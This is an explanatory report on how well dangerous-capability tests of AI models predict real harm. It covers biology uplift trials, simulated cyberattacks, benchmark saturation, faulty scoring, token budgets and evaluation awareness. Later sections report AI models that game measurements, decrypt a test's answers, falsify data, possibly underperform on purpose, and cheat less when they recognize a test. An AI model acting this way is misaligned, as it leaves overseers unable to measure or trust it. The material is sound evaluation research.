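Some of the gap appears before anyone enters a laboratory. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone scored 49 percent on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices using AI scored 25 percent. People get less out of a model than it is capable of when they ask the wrong question, reject a right answer, or accept a wrong one. Benchmarks avoid most of these problems because experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts, which a novice with a failed experiment may not be able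 to identify.

Anthropic saw the same problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't know how carried the errors forward.

Physical skill is another likely reason. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models also sometimes gave bad advice. In the task that required selecting pieces of DNA, people with AI asked for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

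An attack also requires things no model can provide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that information alone may not get someone a laboratory or dangerous materials. It lists how test performance translates into risk as one of the field's open questions.

### Why a trial ages

Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks after long preparation, and its results came out in February 2026, six months after it ended. It took a team of four more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way. METR estimates that LAB-Bench cost more than the trial, at $2.9 million, and therefore argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding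 people who can run such studies.

METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quick benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. In principle, this would provide the evidence of predictive validity that benchmarks lack. If novices gained little from a model that scored 40 percent and a lot from one that scored 60 percent, a developer would have some idea of what a score of 55 percent means. A single trial can't show how novices' gains change with benchmark scores, because it covers only one generation of models.

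METR acknowledges that the proposal has a limit. If a later trial shows that a model is riskier than expected, a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Two readings of the weak result

One reading of the laboratory trial is that benchmarks exaggerate the danger. METR partly agrees, concluding that the models of the time posed less risk than most experts had thought from benchmark results alone. A few findings also count against the idea that the novices just needed to use AI more. In the cell-growing task, for instance, heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed than light users.

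On the other reading, the trial understates what models can do for more capable users. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture, although a model could have checked one for signs of trouble. A determined group could practice for months. After a model's release, other people may also build tools that make it easier to use.

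The best evidence that skilled users gain more comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the pairs without one beat all three. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

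Every pair had AI, so the exercise can't show directly how much the model added, and six pairs is a small sample. When Anthropic repeated it with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. All of this was desk work. In a separate June trial, five teams of non-experts planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.

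The two readings are compatible because they concern different people and different models. The benchmark scores of mid-2025 seem to have been a poor guide to what untrained people could do in a laboratory, but this is only weak reassurance about what trained biologists could do with the models of late 2026. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

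### From a trial result to a risk of harm

Even a precise trial would measure success at laboratory tasks, not the number of attacks. To help connect the two, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the median respondent expected 12 percent of people to finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, expecting 30 and 40 percent, but the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

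The respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent finished with AI and 5 percent without, the median was 0.7 percent. So the forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because an outbreak also requires many other things to happen.

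This is a sensible way to connect a trial to harm, and it makes the assumptions visible. But nobody can check the estimates of outbreak risk, and the people who made them had just overestimated by a factor of five how many novices would finish with AI.

The respondents expected 7 percent of people using AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. If about 6.6 percent again succeeded without AI, a repeat with 153 people would probably fail to detect either difference.

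### Simulated networks and recorded attacks

Cybersecurity tests can come closer to the real activity, because a model can attack a practice network without hurting anyone. But the Frontier Model Forum cautions that "capture the flag" puzzles reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks. Practice networks, called cyber ranges, are more realistic but usually lack active defenders (people or software that notice an intruder and respond).

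Defenders could have a large effect. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Suppose defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, and noticing any step ended the attack. The chance of completing all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19 percent, so the success rate would fall from 60 percent to about 12 percent. With a 10 percent chance of detection per step, it would fall to about 2 percent.

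These numbers are invented. A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low, because criminals can choose among many targets. If they can cheaply attack a thousand companies, a 2 percent success rate gives them 20 victims. They can also help the model when it gets stuck, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. Tests on a simulated network can therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company while understating the danger to everyone else.

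Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers could in principle check test scores against recorded incidents, which they can't do for biology. A confirmed attack carried out mostly by a model would prove that its abilities extend beyond practice networks, but it wouldn't show how often such attacks succeed, because investigators rarely learn about failed attempts. A lack of confirmed cases would prove even less, since many victims don't report attacks and criminals have no reason to disclose their tools.

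Total losses are also an imprecise measure of the harm AI causes. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would raise yearly cybercrime losses by about 14 percent. But their highest estimate of existing losses is ten times their lowest, so a rise of that size could easily go unnoticed. Even a clear rise in 2026 could have come from better reporting or more criminals. To check the prediction, investigators would need to record for each case whether the attackers used AI, which model they used, and which steps it carried out.

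## When models reach the top of a benchmark

Even a benchmark that predicted harm perfectly would stop being useful once every new model got nearly full marks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks for this problem, called saturation. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high.

By one definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but could still go much higher, the benchmark is stagnated, meaning that progress has stalled but a new kind of model might restart it.

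### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a leaderboard with the fifth best. They divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce, and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best scores are equal, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows. Saturation counts as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 92 and 88 percent on a benchmark with 400 questions. The method gives a standard error of 9.5 points, so R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84.

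The formula does not compare the models' scores with a perfect score. If the two models scored 42 and 40 percent on the same benchmark, the index would be 0.98, even though neither had solved half the questions. Top models can have similarly low scores because they all lack the same skill, because the test has too few questions to reveal real differences, or because some official answers are wrong. The index is the same in each case, and Akhtar and colleagues admit that saturation and stagnation are often hard to distinguish.

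The count of 29 also depends on how the standard error is calculated, which is debatable. Akhtar and colleagues base it on the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. They do this because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and counting them all would make even tiny gaps look meaningful. If all 400 questions counted, the index in the first example would drop from 0.84 to 0.03. When they counted every question in the real benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks kept the same label. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

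### What a low score can rule out

Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered a useful task. But when models saturate a test of a dangerous ability, developers can no longer use the test to show that a model is not dangerous.

Most of these tests measure skills that are necessary for an attack but not sufficient. Suppose 20 of 100 models could guide a novice through a cyberattack. All 20 pass a test of basic hacking, and so do 24 of the 80 harmless models. The developer can clear the 56 models that fail. About 45 percent of the 44 that pass are dangerous, so a pass is a reason to investigate further.

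Now suppose the harmless models improve until they all pass too. The developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger in any model. Passing is not evidence of danger either, because a model that passes has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, which is what the developer would have estimated without the test.

A low score is reassuring only if an attacker needs the skill being tested, the test measured the model's full ability, and correct answers were marked correct. If any of these conditions fails, a dangerous model can get a low score.

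A test can also stop ruling out danger long before it is saturated. Anthropic considers a score on the Virology Capabilities Test notable if it reaches the human experts' average of 22.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent. The test can still distinguish the two models and measure further improvement, but both scores are too high to rule out danger.

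### How Cybench wore out

Claude models went from solving less than a fifth of Cybench's tasks to solving all those tested in about a year. AI World puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at just over 17 percent. *Section 3: Cyber*, which summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89 percent of the tasks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96 percent, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved them all. Anthropic could run only 35 of the 40 tasks, and AI World reports that Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 tries per task for its full score. Anthropic still judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative".

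Anterola and colleagues also ruled out Cybench because it was saturated. They back up their 32-step simulated attack with BountyBench, on which the best models had solved at most 5 of 47 tasks on the first try. Anthropic moved to CyberGym, which uses real software flaws, and by September it was reporting results on several other tests, including ExploitBench and one named after Firefox 147.

In spring 2026, before developers switched to harder tests, some people wrongly concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that scores on many of the benchmarks used were close to the maximum, so the results couldn't show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about equal to GPT-5.5.

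### When the tests of AI research ran out

Anthropic used a set of automated tests to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI research. In one test, the model rewrites code to run faster, and a 300-fold speedup counts as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Across the tests, it passed every mark set at four or eight hours of human work and two thirds of those set at 40 hours. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided evidence that a model was below its threshold.

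Instead, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model. Its responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety framework, judged that Mythos Preview did "not seem close" to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model kept rerunning identical code to get a lucky speed measurement, then recorded it as a new best.

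This evidence is relevant because it concerns the actual work that the threshold describes. But outsiders cannot reproduce it, and the people who judge the model are employees of the company that wants to release it. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to explain the basis for such a judgement to others, because the model does so well on any task precise enough to be a formal test.

Independent testers have had similar trouble. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities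 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on METR's tests of public models, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title.

METR then gained much more access to Anthropic. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), its staff examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so even this unusually thorough study did not establish whether the company had crossed it.

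### Contamination and faulty scoring

A faulty test can also make high scores misleading. In SWE-bench Verified, once the most prominent test of programming ability, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic checks test the result. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had checks that rejected working solutions.

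The first fault is contamination, meaning that test items or close variants appear in a model's training data. Benchmarks and their solutions are often public, and developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. A model can then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out.

The second fault is in the scoring. Some checks accept only one of several correct solutions, and others test for things that weren't in the task. For example, a model might repair a date function correctly but fail because the check requires an error message with particular wording.

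Faulty checks can lower a model's score and memorized solutions can raise it, so either can put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 95 percent, and the checks on 10 percent of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution except the original programmer's. A model that can solve every task by its own methods scores 90 percent and stays below the threshold. A less able model that has memorized the original solutions could score 96 percent and cross it.

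For a test of dangerous abilities, faulty scoring is usually a worse problem than contamination, because it can make a dangerous model look harmless, while contamination mostly causes false alarms. For a test of refusals, contamination is worse, because a model that has learned to refuse the published requests will look safer than it is.

Both faults are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including contamination and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Those 40 were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also older, so the faults may not be the reason.

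### The cost of replacing a test

A threshold based on a benchmark can no longer distinguish between leading models once they all reach the top of that benchmark. The developer in the ransomware example restricted access to any model that could solve half of the hardest Cybench tasks. Leading models now solve all of them, so the developer must either restrict every new model or write a new rule. To write a new rule, it has to decide which CyberGym score indicates the same danger as solving half of the hardest Cybench tasks. By then it may already know its latest model's CyberGym score, and it has an incentive to set the new threshold just above that score.

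A threshold also needs to specify which version of the new test it uses. Anterola and colleagues report a top score of about 20 percent on the full CyberGym set, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on a subset with OpenAI's own harness. A threshold of "50 percent on CyberGym" could therefore be far off or already passed, depending on the version.

Replacing a test also interrupts the record of progress. If the best model scored 60 percent on the old test last year and a new model scores 30 percent on a harder one, the two scores don't show how much models have improved. To measure the improvement, the developer must run several older models on the new test, which costs money and is possible only if those models are still available.

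### Tests that might last longer

The obvious remedy is a larger or harder test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend adding questions because benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Their formula partly explains this result, since extra questions reduce the standard error, but a larger test can in fact detect smaller differences. Harder questions are difficult to produce quickly enough. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks before it could establish an upper limit for Mythos 5, and Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks it tracked were too easy for Mythos Preview.

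Keeping the questions secret prevents models from memorizing them. Anthropic used a private test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, in which participants design genetic sequences that have never been published. Mythos Preview outperformed at least three quarters of the 57 human participants, though not the best of them. Contamination can't explain that result. But secrecy doesn't stop models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although they had only four private ones, too few to be conclusive. Private questions also make it harder for outsiders to check for scoring errors.

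Another approach is to use a measure that has no maximum in principle. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Testers still need tasks long enough to measure it, and METR extended its set in early 2026 because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In March it tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With an interval this wide, a developer with a threshold of 24 hours couldn't tell whether the model had crossed it.

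Anthropic's speedup test has no maximum score either. A future model could reach a 1,000-fold speedup, but the highest human reference point is 300-fold, so nobody would know what the extra speed meant for the pace of research.

Expert grading of long exercises is also open-ended. In the biology exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to match the teams' reports, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the upper biological threshold, but complains that the company never said what result would have crossed it. That criticism seems fair, because although experts can recognize abilities that a fixed test would miss, a company that sets no number in advance can describe each improvement as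 modest.

### Linking old tests to new ones

An index that combines many benchmarks could preserve both the trend and the threshold. The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it use item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on a common scale. The simplest form of this method uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

Suppose two older models take both tests. The first scores 50 percent on the old test and 10 percent on the new one, so its odds of a correct answer fall from 1 to 1/9. The second scores 90 and 50 percent, so its odds fall from 9 to 1. For both models, the odds on the new test are one-ninth of those on the old one. A new model that scores 90 percent on the new test has odds of 9, which correspond to odds of 81 on the old test, or about 99 percent. The developer can convert its threshold the same way, so 50 percent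 on the old test becomes 10 percent on the new one.

This solves much of the problem of replacing a test, as long as the old and new tests measure the same ability. Developers can't assume that they do for safety behavior, because Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among refusal and bias benchmarks.

The method still needs tests near the level of the best models. Anthropic built its index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but few of those benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Its estimates of its recent rate of progress ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the two periods. The index also measures general ability, so it can show that a model is unusually capable but not whether it is dangerous in biology or hacking.

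### Who maintains safety benchmarks

All of these remedies require someone to keep a benchmark up to date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks in companies or universities. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He assumes a question stops being valid as soon as he shares it, and he estimates an expiry date for each set he publishes. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

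The benchmark developers knew about contamination and saturation but had little reason to act. Updates take time and money, and one developer needed new data that was hard to obtain. Another had planned to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Benchmark developers also have no accepted rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Software developers routinely publish version numbers and warn users when a version is out of date, but no similar system exists for benchmarks.

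The interviewees hoped that their benchmarks would help people measure progress, compare companies and hold developers accountable. But for their own safety decisions, those in industry relied on internal tests, records of how people used their products and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, which they could update continually, rather than on published benchmarks. One interviewee suspected that companies publicize safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

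The five interviewees, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the whole field, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias, not weapons or hacking. But their accounts reveal a problem for any government that wants to write a public benchmark into a rule, a use one of them suggested. The benchmark's creator may have no funding to maintain it and may not know the rule exists. Li and colleagues propose that a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collect information on who uses each benchmark and pass it to the creators. Akhtar and colleagues would have creators decide from the start when they will revise or retire a benchmark. A regulator could require both before relying on a benchmark. It could also require developers to run the old and new tests side by side for a time, so that it can convert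 the threshold to the new test before models reach the top of the old one.

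## How test conditions change a result

Running an old and a new test side by side helps only if the testers keep everything else the same. A model's score depends on the test conditions, such as its instructions and tools, how long it can work and how many attempts it gets. Changing any of these can move the model across a threshold.

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts in one test and 6 of 10 in a later test, which used a newer version of the model. AISI also recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5, while Anterola and colleagues give 2, citing OpenAI's system card.

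### Getting a model to show what it can do

To find out the most a model could do for an attacker, testers have to try about as hard as the attacker would. They call this effort elicitation, and refusals are a common obstacle to it. If a model refuses 30 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 60 of the other 70, it scores 60 percent. An attacker who got around the refusals might succeed on closer to 86 percent. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to distinguish refusals from inability and to ask for the same knowledge in several different ways.

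The harness matters more as tasks get longer, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a long cyberattack produces far more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a harness that replaced the earlier part of the record with the model's own summary once the total passed 130,000 tokens. Without something similar, a model may have to stop before finishing an attack, and testers could mistake this for a lack of skill.

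McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit many answers to each task. In one version of the experiment, models received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other they received only confirmation that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 points without it.

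Which of the two figures is correct depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, so a test with feedback is reasonably realistic. Someone following a laboratory procedure may not find out for days that a step went wrong, so a test with instant feedback would exaggerate how much a model could help.

The scoring rule also affects the result. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On a medical benchmark, the models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

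### The token budget

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write before the test stops. Anterola and colleagues cite a study in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the 32-step attack by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. They describe this as a gain in the success rate, but it presumably refers to the number of steps completed, since no model released before April 2026 had finished the attack.

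Later results qualify the claim about the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on the same attack, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had leveled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Other benchmarks responded very differently to a larger budget. The table shows the average gains for six models.

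| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

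The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Gains in programming were small partly because the token budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference, so a low score doesn't always mean the model ran out of tokens.

A larger token budget often raises a model's success rate on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the testing firm Irregular, found that about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates the danger of testing with too small a budget with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million.

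If that model gained the same amount with every doubling of the token budget, it would score 17.5 percent at 10 million tokens and about 23 percent at 20 million. Both budgets are ordinary, but the model would cross a 20 percent safety threshold only with the larger one. Unless the threshold specifies a budget, a developer can stay below it by stopping the test early.

The effect is largest on long tasks, which are also the most worrying. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. The 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview would have looked as incapable of finishing the attack as a model from 2024. Ten separate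 attempts at that limit would not have helped, even though they add up to the full 100 million tokens.

Small token budgets can also hide how fast models are improving. AISI measured the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, that length rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

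METR (2026) discusses two ways to set a budget. Testers can give every model the same budget, which makes comparisons fair and can keep the best models from all reaching the top score. Or they can raise the budget until the score stops improving, which gets closer to measuring a model's full ability, but the score may still be improving at the largest budget they can afford. AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks.

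A threshold for every developer probably has to use a fixed budget, because otherwise the developer that spends the most on testing would get the highest scores. But tokens keep getting cheaper, so an attack that only a wealthy group could afford this year may be affordable to ordinary criminals next year. A regulator would have to raise the budget as prices fell. Irregular's suggested measure, cost per success, would help. If ten attempts cost $60 each and two succeed, each success costs $300, which a regulator can compare with what criminals might earn from the attack.

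### What ten attempts can show

A model can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next, even under identical conditions. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. Anterola and colleagues use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which includes every true success rate under which the observed result would not be too unlikely. For GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

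Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, which gives an interval from 26 to 88 percent that overlaps widely with the interval for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good and had eight successes between them, a split at least as uneven as six and two would occur about 17 percent of the time. These runs alone therefore don't show that Mythos Preview finishes the attack more often, although other tests suggest that it is better at hacking.

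Zero successes are easy to overinterpret. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which failed all ten attempts, Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5 percent. The upper end of the interval is the rate *p* at which ten straight failures would have a 2.5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.31

The result is thus compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 15 times, which lowers the limit only to about 22 percent. To support "below 5 percent" on the same interval, testers would need enough straight failures, *n*, to satisfy

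0.95^*n* ≤ 0.025

and the smallest such number is 72. A one-sided 95 percent limit, which considers only how high the rate might be, would require 59. Of course, the true rates may well be below 5 percent. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, so it was usually far from finishing, but ten failures can't establish the figure.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to running more attempts. In AISI's March study, an attempt on a smaller hacking task, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If an attempt with 100 million tokens cost $120, 72 attempts would cost less than $9,000, though the most expensive models would cost more.

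More attempts on the same practice network would show how reliably a model can attack that network, but not how well it would attack one with different software and weaknesses.

### A trigger that fires on one success

Anterola and colleagues suggest that developers add stronger safeguards when the lower end of the exact interval is above zero. They want this threshold to require more than a single lucky result, but one success is enough to meet it.

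To see why, consider a model that succeeds once in *n* attempts. The lower end of its interval is the rate at which at least one success would have a 2.5 percent chance:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025

The calculation gives 0.25 percent for ten attempts and about 0.0025 percent for a thousand. It never gives zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero could not have succeeded even once. The calculation therefore adds no protection against a chance success. It also can't detect a success caused by a fault in the test, such as a password left in a file.

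A rule could add that protection by requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a minimum rate, such as 5 percent. A model would then need three successes in 10 attempts or 11 in 100. The table shows how likely each rule is to catch a model at different true success rates.

| True success rate | 1 success in 10 | 3 successes in 10 | 11 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
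| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 99% |
| 60% | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |

With only ten attempts, the minimum rate makes the rule much too weak. A model that breaks into one network in five would fail to trigger it about two times out of three. With a hundred attempts, this model would trigger the rule almost every time, and a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time still would not.

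The stricter rule would cover Mythos Preview based on the real results. It would also cover GPT-5.5 with the three successes that AISI reported, but not with two, so the safeguards OpenAI had to add would depend on the result of one attempt.

Anterola and colleagues' rule of acting on a single success is reasonable as a deliberately cautious one, provided that someone examines the successful attempt to rule out a fault. One genuine success proves that the attack is possible, and criminals can keep trying. A model with a 1 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. But the same model would trigger the rule only 10 percent of the time in a ten-attempt test, so a company that wanted to avoid the trigger could plan a short test. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, as Anterola and colleagues propose, prevents a company from stopping when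 the results suit it, but a regulator would also have to require enough attempts to detect rare successes.

A simple compromise would be to require two successes. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts.

### When a model recognizes a test

More attempts don't help if a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. It is a validity problem because testers want to know what a model does in ordinary use.

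A model's ability to recognize a test mostly affects tests of behavior. In an invented example, a model recognizes a test in 40 percent of attempts and misbehaves in 1 percent of those attempts and 10 percent of the others. The testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 6.4 percent, but if the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, the real rate would be 10 percent. Repeating the test would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

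A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. Its score then overstated its skill at searching. A model that recognized a test of dangerous abilities could also deliberately do badly, making its score too low.

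Evaluators noticed well before 2026 that models can recognize when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized tests of its alignment and often understood their precise purpose. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no measured evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

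Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for it in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Another approach is to look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives a rate from this method, and cheema (2026) discusses newer ones in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

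| Model | What evaluators measured | Share of test runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Stated awareness in Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | Stated awareness in Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Stated awareness in Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of awareness | about 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 35% |
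| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

The rates for different companies aren't comparable, since the tests and methods differ. Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six fairly small models whose weights are public. Given one test prompt and one message from a real conversation, a measure of each model's internal activity identified the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. This suggests that the absence of such signs is weak evidence that a model noticed nothing. However, the internal measure may partly reflect other differences between test prompts and ordinary messages, so it doesn't show that the models had concluded they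 were being tested.

Some evaluators have stopped drawing conclusions from such tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model talked so often about being tested. Apollo was similarly cautious about Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, and that many runs would normally be enough to estimate a rate quite precisely. But because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was short, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way.

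### How much awareness changes behavior

A high rate of recognition matters only if the model acts on it, and the evidence that models do is mixed. The largest measured effect comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

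This experiment used a single task, and its author calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a developer that tested Fable 5.2 in an obvious test environment could underestimate the model's cheating by a factor of almost five.

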